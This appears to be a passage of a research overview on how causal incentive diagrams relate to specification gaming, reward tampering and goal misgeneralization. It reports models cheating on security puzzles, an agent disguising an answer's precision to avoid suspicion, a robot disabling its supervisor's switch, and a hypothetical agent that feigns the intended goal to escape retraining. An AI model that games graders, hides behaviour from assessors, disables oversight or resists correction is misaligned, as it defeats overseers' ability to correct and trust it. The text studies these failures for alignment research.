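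Instructions leave every path open but still change behaviour. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on the same 23 security puzzles, in which the agent breaks into a practice system to recover a hidden string called a flag. The researchers, who work for a security company, defined cheating as looking up a published solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. With no instruction about cheating, models attempted to cheat on an average of 33.0 percent of the puzzles, from 0 percent for DeepSeek-R1-0528 to 65.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. An instruction to solve the puzzles legitimately lowered the average to 18.6 percent. A stricter instruction that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure lowered it to 8.5 percent.

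The threat of failure can be drawn in the diagram as a new path from cheating to a lower score. The milder instruction included no threat and did not change the scoring, so it should not have changed the behaviour of an agent whose only goal was to recover the flag. Yet with it, Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate fell from 65.2 to 8.7 percent. This may be partly because the first condition did not forbid web searches, so the models may not have known that looking up a solution was unwelcome. But that explanation assumes that the models try to do what the user wants, and it does not fit Gemini 3 Flash, whose rate rose from 30.4 to 69.6 percent under the milder instruction before falling to 0 under the stricter one.

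Instructions also work unevenly. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the exploit being tested, gaming fell close to zero in a setting where a sales assistant could reach its quota by logging invalid sales, but it fell much less on coding problems with one incorrect test. They point out that a real user would not know every exploit in advance and so could not write such a specific warning.

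Wording about incentives may affect a model's behavior less than a direct instruction does. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) reports 240 trials with two models, in which framing a task in terms of incentives had no detectable effect on success. The trials did not measure cheating, so they do not show whether such wording would make a model game its score.

### One reward, several learning algorithms

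Two agents trained on the same reward can also differ because their training algorithms differ. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen action is not always the one carried out, for instance because a supervisor steps in. It extends the Markov decision process with a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary Markov decision process, this is the policy's probability of choosing a in s.

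An invented example illustrates the proven differences between the kinds of algorithm. A robot can walk down a corridor to a goal that gives a reward of 10, but half the time a supervisor stops it in the corridor, which ends the episode with no reward. The robot can also disable the supervisor's switch first, which reduces its reward by 2, and then always reach the goal. The table gives the value each kind of algorithm assigns to the two plans, without discounting for delay.

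| Algorithm | How it values being in the corridor | Go straight | Disable the switch first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | By the average reward that actually follows | 5 | 8 | Disable |
| Q-learning | By the best next action, as if it were certain to happen | 10 | 8 | Go straight |
| Sarsa, "virtual" version | By the next action the policy chooses | 10 | 8 | Go straight |
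| Sarsa, "empirical" version | By the next action actually carried out | 5 | 8 | Disable |

Sarsa resembles Q-learning, but it values the next state using an action drawn from the current behaviour instead of the best available action. Langlois and Everitt show that both versions of Sarsa learn about the policy they are following, but only one ignores the supervisor. This contradicts earlier researchers' suspicion that whether an algorithm ignores the supervisor depends on whether it learns about the policy it is following.

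They describe the results with influence diagrams in which the learning algorithm chooses a whole policy. Under reward maximisation, which includes methods that try out policies and keep the successful ones, the diagram admits two incentives to get around the supervisor. The policy may steer towards states where the supervisor interferes less, as the robot does when it disables the switch. It may also avoid interference at the present step, for example by having internals that falsely look harmless to an overseer who inspects them. Empirical Sarsa admits only the incentive to steer. The diagram for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa admits neither, because these algorithms converge on the policy that would be best if nobody ever interfered. Because of this indifference to interference, such an agent also fails to avoid damaging itself in ways that would spoil its later actions.

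The same contrast applies to agents whose reward function may change. An algorithm that accounts for what it will actually do after a change resembles the TI-considering agent, which anticipates pursuing the changed goal and so protects its present one. Q-learning resembles the TI-ignoring agent because it assumes that it will next take the action its present estimates rate best.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* explains that such a diagram represents the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises, which may differ from the structure that generates its data. An analyst who draws only the real environment, with the real reward, will wrongly predict that the Q-learning robot disables the switch, even though every arrow in the diagram is correct. The theorems describe the policies these algorithms eventually converge to in small, finite worlds. Large language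 models are far from that setting, so the theorems do not by themselves predict how a particular language model will respond to a supervisor.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

The learning algorithm makes the choices in these diagrams, so an incentive describes which policies training favours, not whether the resulting policy seeks reward. Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", that we should not assume it does. In common forms of reinforcement learning, reward is a number that determines how strongly an update reinforces the agent's most recent actions. The agent need not observe or represent that number. Training therefore produces whatever dispositions led to reward in the situations the agent met, and these may have nothing to do with reward itself.

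Exploration is one reason the difference matters. Suppose the coding agent starts with a one-in-a-million chance of rewriting the scorer in any episode and trains for 10,000 episodes. The chance that it ever tries is about 1 percent. If it never tries, the reward of 2 never reinforces rewriting the scorer, and the agent may settle on special-casing or on honest work. The control incentive on the scorer exists throughout, because its definition depends on the best available policy and not on how an agent would find it.

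Foresight gives a capable agent a second reason not to tamper. An agent that has come to care about working programs might predict that rewriting the scorer would lead the reward to reinforce rewriting and change what it cares about. It then has a reason to leave the scorer alone, much as a person may refuse an addictive drug because they foresee what it would make them want.

The reply is that more capable systems can learn about an exploit without first finding it by chance. R1-Zero read the checking script and worked out what would pass. Developers also train one model on many tasks, each with its own flawed score, and the habit that raises the score on all of them is to work out what the grader checks for and provide it. A model with this habit might not value reward for its own sake, but it would behave much as the diagram predicts, even on tasks it had never seen. Turner argues against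 assuming that models seek reward, but does not rule it out.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues recently compared four pairs of openly available models before and after training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed specifications more often, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

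Much of that training consisted of mathematics and coding problems. Turner's account predicts the large increase in gaming on coding tasks, because habits reinforced in training should return in similar situations. The smaller increase on other tasks suggests that something more general also spreads, though this could be a greater ability to carry out exploits, since some earlier models struggled to make any progress on the more complicated tasks. The researchers say they cannot determine how much of the gaming comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning it teaches.

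Their multiple-choice questions give the most direct evidence that models will follow a stated score. In one setting, the prompt tells the model that the grader will give the most points to a particular wrong answer. This setting had one of the three highest average rates of gaming. But it is a weak test of whether a model values reward, because the model may reasonably read the prompt as an instruction about which answer the user wants.

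Thaman summarises work from 2025 in which training on harmless exploits led models to find new ones and sometimes to behave harmfully in other ways. In his own benchmark, models with readable reasoning explicitly justified 72 percent of their exploits, usually as a way to save time or produce a valid submission. This is evidence that the models often thought about the checker. It is less clear that they thought about reward, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision. Secure AI Now describes a case from METR's report in which an agent accidentally saw the right answer and then widened its confidence interval so that its result would not look suspiciously precise. The agent evidently considered how an assessor would react, so it was doing more than repeating a habit that had earned reward.

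We cannot tell from a control incentive which of these descriptions fits a given model, because the incentive is the same for all of them. Intent can differ between models because it depends on the policy an agent actually has. As Carey explains, under the definitions of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2015) and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), an agent intends to influence an outcome if doing so is the reason its choice is optimal. *The Reasons that Agents Act*, by Ward and colleagues, drops the requirement of optimality and suggests inferring intent from behaviour. Suppose a coding agent special-cases the tests. To find out whether it intends the tests to pass, a researcher could make it clear to the agent that they will pass whatever it writes, and see whether it stops special-casing. Two models that face the same tests, and so the same incentives, could react differently. The result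 still depends on what the model believes about its situation and what it is trying to achieve, and the researcher has to infer both.

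## Why goal misgeneralization has no definition in terms of incentives

When a capable agent games its specification or tampers with its reward, we can learn something about the task from its incentives, because an agent that cared only about reward would do the same. Goal misgeneralization is harder to describe with incentives, because an agent that cared only about reward would do what the designer wanted. The misgeneralizing agent fails because training gave it a different goal.

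### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps. Reaching the coin gave the only reward, 10, and ended the episode. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

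The agent was perhaps not completely indifferent to the coin. Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to estimate how often an agent runs into it by accident. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than this estimate implies. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably.

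*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also found that more varied training levels prevented the failure in CoinRun. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), reproduced the failure with the same amount of training. It also reported that a second agent generalised correctly after it continued learning, without reward information, in levels with the coin elsewhere.

### Two definitions based on behaviour

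Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as low reward in a new environment combined with behaviour that looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a fixed set of reactions. To check whether the behaviour looks goal-directed, they compare the probability of the agent's path if it came from an agent pursuing a reward function drawn from a list of candidates with its probability if it came from a device following fixed rules.

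Langosco and colleagues tried this on invented policies in a 20 by 20 grid. The test gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent both to a policy that always went to the goal's old location and to one that found the goal wherever it was. A policy that had memorised one route, and moved at random whenever it was off that route, got 0.07. The test therefore distinguishes misgeneralization from incompetence, but the reward is needed to distinguish it from success. They acknowledge that it is hard to choose a sensible list of candidate goals and that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments.

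Shah and colleagues give a definition that does not require reinforcement learning. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, makes it do the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if, without any tuning, we can view it as doing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs if three conditions hold in the test setting:

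- the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal

They call their definition of capability provisional, and they do not require the model to represent a goal internally.

One of Shah and colleagues' examples is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner that knew the order often went first, and the agent learned to follow it. They then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included its penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They count only the first failure as goal misgeneralization, because in the second the agent lost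 its skill.

They also gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example conversations in which it asked a user for the values of two unknown letters and then evaluated an expression such as x + y − 3. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked the user what 6 was. The examples were correct, but they fitted the goal of asking only for missing values and the goal of always asking something before answering equally well.

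It is often unclear whether the feedback used to train a language model was correct. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues speculate that it had mostly seen innocent questions in training, for which an informative answer was always right. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred informative answers even when those were harmful. In that case the feedback was wrong and the example is not goal misgeneralization.

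More recent language model agents raise the same question. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, says that training on feedback may reward work that looks correct instead of work that is correct. An agent that learned to produce convincing work this way would be pursuing what its reward encouraged, so its failure would be closer to specification gaming than to goal misgeneralization. The survey also says that scoring each step of a model's reasoning can expose local errors, mostly in mathematics, but that this does not show that such scoring can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

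### The incentives in the coin game

A small invented version of CoinRun has four places, numbered 1 to 4, and the level ends at place 4. The agent sees the coin's place, L, and then chooses where to go, D. C is 1 if the agent goes to the coin's place (D = L) and 0 otherwise, and the reward R equals C. E is 1 if the agent goes to place 4 and 0 otherwise. In the causal diagram, arrows run from L to D and C, from D to C and E, and from C to R.

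In training, L is always 4, so the agent earns 1 whether it follows the coin or always goes to the end. In deployment, L is equally likely to be any of the four places, so following the coin still earns 1, but always going to the end earns 0.25 on average.

| | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward from following the coin | 1 | 1 |
| Expected reward from always going to the end | 1 | 0.25 |
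| Response incentive on L (coin's place)? | No | Yes |
| Control incentive on C (coin reached)? | Yes | Yes |
| Control incentive on E (end reached)? | No | No |

A response incentive on L requires every optimal policy to change its decision under some change to L. In training, the policy of always going to the end is optimal and makes the same decision whatever L is, so L has no response incentive. In deployment, the only optimal policy is to go wherever the coin is, so L has a response incentive.

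C has a control incentive in training because every optimal policy goes to place 4 when the coin is there. If the agent had gone to place 1 instead, C would have been 0, and setting C to 0 lowers the reward from 1 to 0. C has this incentive whether the agent follows the coin or always goes to the end.

No path runs from E to R, so the diagram test rules out a control incentive on E in every model with this diagram. But the second agent pursues E. The theorem is still correct, because the agent still gets the coin and the reward if we set E to 0 while it goes to place 4. Training can produce an agent that pursues E even though the agent gains no reward through E.

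### Why redrawing the diagram does not help

The same problem arises with any diagram, because agents in the same model have the same incentives. A definition that used only incentives would have to give the same classification to the agent that follows the coin and the agent that always goes to the end, and it would be wrong about one of them. Considering the deployment model as well does not help, because the two agents share that model too.

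Adding an arrow from E to C, so that reaching the end causes reaching the coin, still doesn't let us tell the agents apart. An analyst might want this arrow because the agent gets the coin in training by reaching the end. If we add it and say that C copies E when the coin is at place 4, then E has a control incentive in training, because setting E to 0 lowers the reward to 0. But the agent that follows the coin also has this incentive.

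Replacing incentives with intention does not solve the problem either, even though two agents in the same model can have different intentions. In the original diagram, E has no path to R, so the second agent does not intend, under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, to reach the end of the level.

Ties between optimal policies caused a similar problem for definitions of gaming, but in those examples an agent that cheated was still optimal. The agent that always goes to the end is not optimal in deployment, so definitions about optimal policies do not describe it.

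Everitt and colleagues, who developed the incentive definitions, write in their paper on reward tampering that their focus is "solely on outer alignment", the problem of choosing a training objective that encourages what the designer wants. Shah and colleagues place goal misgeneralization under inner alignment, the problem of getting the trained model to pursue that objective. The Causal Incentives Working Group, which includes Everitt and Carey, planned to follow an article on misspecified rewards with one on misgeneralization, but the second was delayed.

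### Comparing training with deployment

The best incentive-based definition would compare the training and deployment models. In the coin game, L has a response incentive in deployment but not in training. We could say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent has to respond to something in deployment that it could ignore in training.

The new response incentive does indicate a risk. The coin is always at place 4 in training, so an agent can do anything in the other three cases and still be optimal. That leaves 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 optimal deterministic policies. In deployment, 27 of them earn 0.25, another 27 earn 0.5, nine earn 0.75 and only one earns 1. A designer who noticed the incentive would know to vary the coin's position in training.

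However, the comparison is between the two models and doesn't involve the agent, so an agent that follows the coin also meets the condition. An agent that stands still whenever the coin is not at the end meets it too, although that agent has lost its skill and has not acquired a different goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the policy an agent learns depends largely on how easy it is to learn, for example because it relies on simpler features or because progress toward its goal is more frequent. The arrows in the diagram don't represent how easy a policy is to learn.

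The comparison also misses some real cases of goal misgeneralization. Suppose the coin is at one of the other places in one training level in a thousand. An exactly optimal agent has to respond to L in training, so the response incentive is no longer new in deployment. But an agent that always goes to the end still earns 0.999 on average, and training may not distinguish this from the optimal reward of 1.

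Something similar happened in the cheese maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese randomly within a region in the upper right corner, so the agent had to look for it to take the shortest route. The agent generalised better as the region grew, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

Shah and colleagues found another such case in a small grid where an agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters but earn nothing. An agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes, even though it had often destroyed all the monsters and should have been collecting apples. Monsters were almost always present during training, but if there was any chance of a training episode without them, an optimal agent had to respond to their absence, and the comparison would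 not have indicated a risk. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have the problem.

### Putting the learned goal in the utility node

The incentive definitions work again if the utility node contains the goal the agent learned. Shah and colleagues distinguish the objective a designer has in mind, the one the designer uses to build the system, and the one that best describes what the system does. In the original coin diagram, the utility node contains the second. We can replace it with the third by making the utility copy E instead of C.

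In this new diagram, E has a control incentive because a path runs from D through E to the utility node. C has none because no path leads from it to the utility node. L has no response incentive because the agent's decision alone determines whether the agent reaches the end. The diagram therefore correctly predicts that the agent will go to the end and ignore the coin in deployment.

The explanation, though, depended on choosing E as the agent's goal. Someone who had seen the agent only in training would have had no reason to choose E over C, because both goals fit everything it did there. The prediction's reliability therefore depends on the evidence for the goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, makes the related point that the incentive it studies depends on the objective an agent actually acquires, even when the intended objective was ordinary.

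Watching the agent in deployment narrows down the candidate goals but may leave several. An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level could be trying to move right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, so moving right is the better description of its goal.

The agents in this experiment used a network with two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated how much reward would follow. The second part's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and in 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts had apparently learned different goals, neither of which was the coin. An analyst who wants to put the learned goal in the utility node has to choose which part's goal to use.

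Whether a learned goal is the wrong one also depends on what the designer intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. This is misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things. The agent could not have learned from its training which goal was intended, because every line it saw was yellow.

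The choice of utility can change which failure an analyst identifies. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Suppose the hypothetical coding agent is trained with only two options, idling and honest work, and later gains the ability to rewrite its scorer. An agent that learned to pursue working programs keeps working, while an agent that learned to pursue reward rewrites the scorer. If the utility node contains the reward, the second agent is optimal and its control incentive on the scorer explains the tampering. If the node contains working programs, the second agent has learned the wrong goal. The two failures can also occur together, when a designer specifies a goal imperfectly and the agent generalizes it badly.

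### Inferring a goal from behaviour

If we have to infer the learned goal from the agent's behaviour, we need a method such as *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from what an agent does. Researchers have long known that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. One remedy is to observe the agent in more environments, for example by moving the coin, but this works only if we know how the agent turns its goals into actions.

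In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy π and has to find a pair with p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function there is a planner that fits, since a planner may return π whatever reward function it is given.

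For the agent that always goes to the end, at least four explanations fit:

- It values the end and plans well.
- It values nothing, and its planner always sends it to the end.
- It values the coin, but its planner always sends it to the end.
- It dislikes the end, and its planner always picks the worst option by its own lights.

More observations don't help, because all the explanations predict the same behaviour in any given environment. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because some of the absurd ones are among the simplest possible. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length of a description. Their argument concerns human behaviour, for which a reasonable explanation is long because it has to include many biases. For an agent as simple as the one in the coin game, the first explanation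 is short as well, but the reversed one is nearly as short.

They conclude that inferring a goal requires *normative assumptions*, assumptions about the planner or the reward function that we cannot get from observation. This matters for goal misgeneralization because its definition requires the agent to be competent. The third explanation describes an agent that has the right goal but pursues it badly, which would be a failure of capability. Most people would reject that explanation for an agent that skilfully avoids every obstacle on the way to the end. They would probably be right, but they would be relying on an assumption about how agents plan.

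MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, make such an assumption and use it to measure how strongly a policy appears to pursue a given utility. They assume that an agent pursuing utility U chooses each option d with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d). The number β represents how reliably it picks good options, and β = 0 means that it chooses at random. For a single decision with n options, the measure is

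MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(D | Pa(D)) − log(1/n)],

where π_β is the policy this assumption predicts and MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The measure is the improvement in predicting the agent's decisions over a guess that it chooses at random. In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right. If it always goes toward the cheese, its goal-directedness is log 2, or 0.69. If it does so 80 percent of the time, the value is 0.19.

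We can apply the measure to the coin game, where the highest possible value is log 4, or 1.39.

| Policy | Toward the coin, in training | Toward the end, in training | Toward the coin, in deployment | Toward the end, in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the coin | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Always go to the end | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

The two policies are indistinguishable in training, but the measure clearly separates them in deployment. Goal misgeneralization in this example could therefore be defined as strong goal-directedness toward one utility and none toward the intended one. Unlike the incentive definitions, this one depends on what the agent does.

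It still depends on which goals the analyst thinks to test. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions if we allow any utility function over those actions. In the coin game, E depends only on the agent's decision, so the value of 1.39 could equally result from a habit of choosing place 4. The real CoinRun provides better evidence because the obstacles differ between levels, so the agent needs different actions to reach the end of each one.

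The measure also does not distinguish pursuing something from avoiding it. A policy that minimizes a utility function counts as just as goal-directed as one that maximizes it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative score to policies that do worse than chance. This is a reasonable convention, but it assumes that the agent is not working against its own goal, which is the possibility that Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

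Goals that serve other goals are also difficult to identify. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if some variables block every path between a decision and a target, the decision appears at least as goal-directed toward those variables as toward the target. For example, if the coding agent cannot alter its scorer, its decision affects the reward only through the tests. The agent will then appear at least as goal-directed toward passing the tests as toward the reward, so its behaviour cannot show which of the two it values for its own sake. The difference would matter if the agent later became able to alter the scorer.

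### Seeking reward to protect another goal

An agent's learned goal could also give it a reason to earn the intended reward for a while. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that pursues an undesired goal but knows that its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly. During training, it would behave exactly like a model with the intended goal, so even a perfect reward would not distinguish the two.

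Suppose an agent in the coin game values reaching the end of levels and understands that its developers are testing it. In the test level, the coin is at place 1. If the agent goes to the coin, the developers leave it unchanged and deploy it in ten more levels, where the coin is equally likely to be in each place. If it goes to the end, they retrain it to follow the coin. A retrained agent would reach the end in only a quarter of the ten levels on average.

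| Choice in the test level | End reached in test level | Expected number of later levels where it reaches the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Go to the end | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The agent therefore does best by its own goal if it collects the coin in the test. If we draw a diagram with the learned goal in the utility node, a path runs from the agent's choice through the coin to the developers' decision, and on to the later levels. Reaching the coin has a control incentive, because if the agent failed to reach it, the developers would retrain it and the total would fall from 10 to 2.5. The designer's diagram, with the coin as the utility, also has this control incentive. Both diagrams predict the same behaviour in the test and differ only about what happens afterwards.

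Moving the coin around in training fixes the ordinary CoinRun agent, but it would not expose a model that deceives its developers. Shah and colleagues suggest examining such a model's internal computation, or using other models to help evaluate it, since it must in some sense represent that its behaviour is not what the developers want. They also note that training might then produce a model that deceives these tools too. They did not observe a deceptive model, and their example shows only that correct feedback does not rule one out.

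### A definition with two utilities

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* does define goal misgeneralization within causal influence diagrams, but it uses concepts that the incentive definitions lack. It treats an agent as a map from changes in the environment to policies. An agent is *robustly capable* if its policy is optimal after every such change. For example, a system might answer questions about the weather using reports from a station whose wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. If the system's score depends on the real weather, a robustly capable system that learns of the fault stops using the gauge and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

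Roughly, the definition uses a second utility that has the same optimal policies as the training utility during training. An agent misgeneralizes if it is capable with respect to the second utility instead of the intended one. In the coin game, C and E have the same 64 optimal policies in training, and the agent that always goes to the end is optimal for E wherever the coin is. The definition classifies this agent correctly because it includes both the alternative goal and the agent's behaviour after the change. The paper also proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour guarantees an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The coin game has the same difficulty because no reward in a level with the coin at the end can favour one agent over the other.

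Some researchers add nodes to a causal graph for the rules that determine each variable, including the policy an agent learns. An arrow between two of these nodes means that if we changed the first rule and retrained the system, the second would change. Such a graph can show that an agent's policy depends on its training levels, but researchers still need experiments to find out what goal the training produces. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying how behaviour changes under interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

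A designer can reduce the risk without knowing what the agent has learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies training in which an adversary chooses levels where the agent has the most *regret*, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that always goes to the end has no regret when the coin is there and a regret of 1 when the coin is elsewhere, so the adversary moves the coin. Choosing the levels with the lowest reward can fail, because a level in which nobody can reach the coin gives every agent a reward of 0, so agents can't learn from it where to go.

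This method can only use variation that the adversary can create. Shah and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to schedule a woman's meetings with friends, which were always in restaurants. When the pandemic begins, she prefers video calls, but the assistant keeps booking restaurants and tries to persuade her to go. To distinguish the goal of meeting where she prefers from the goal of meeting in restaurants, its training would have needed to include a pandemic or something else that made her want to stay at home.
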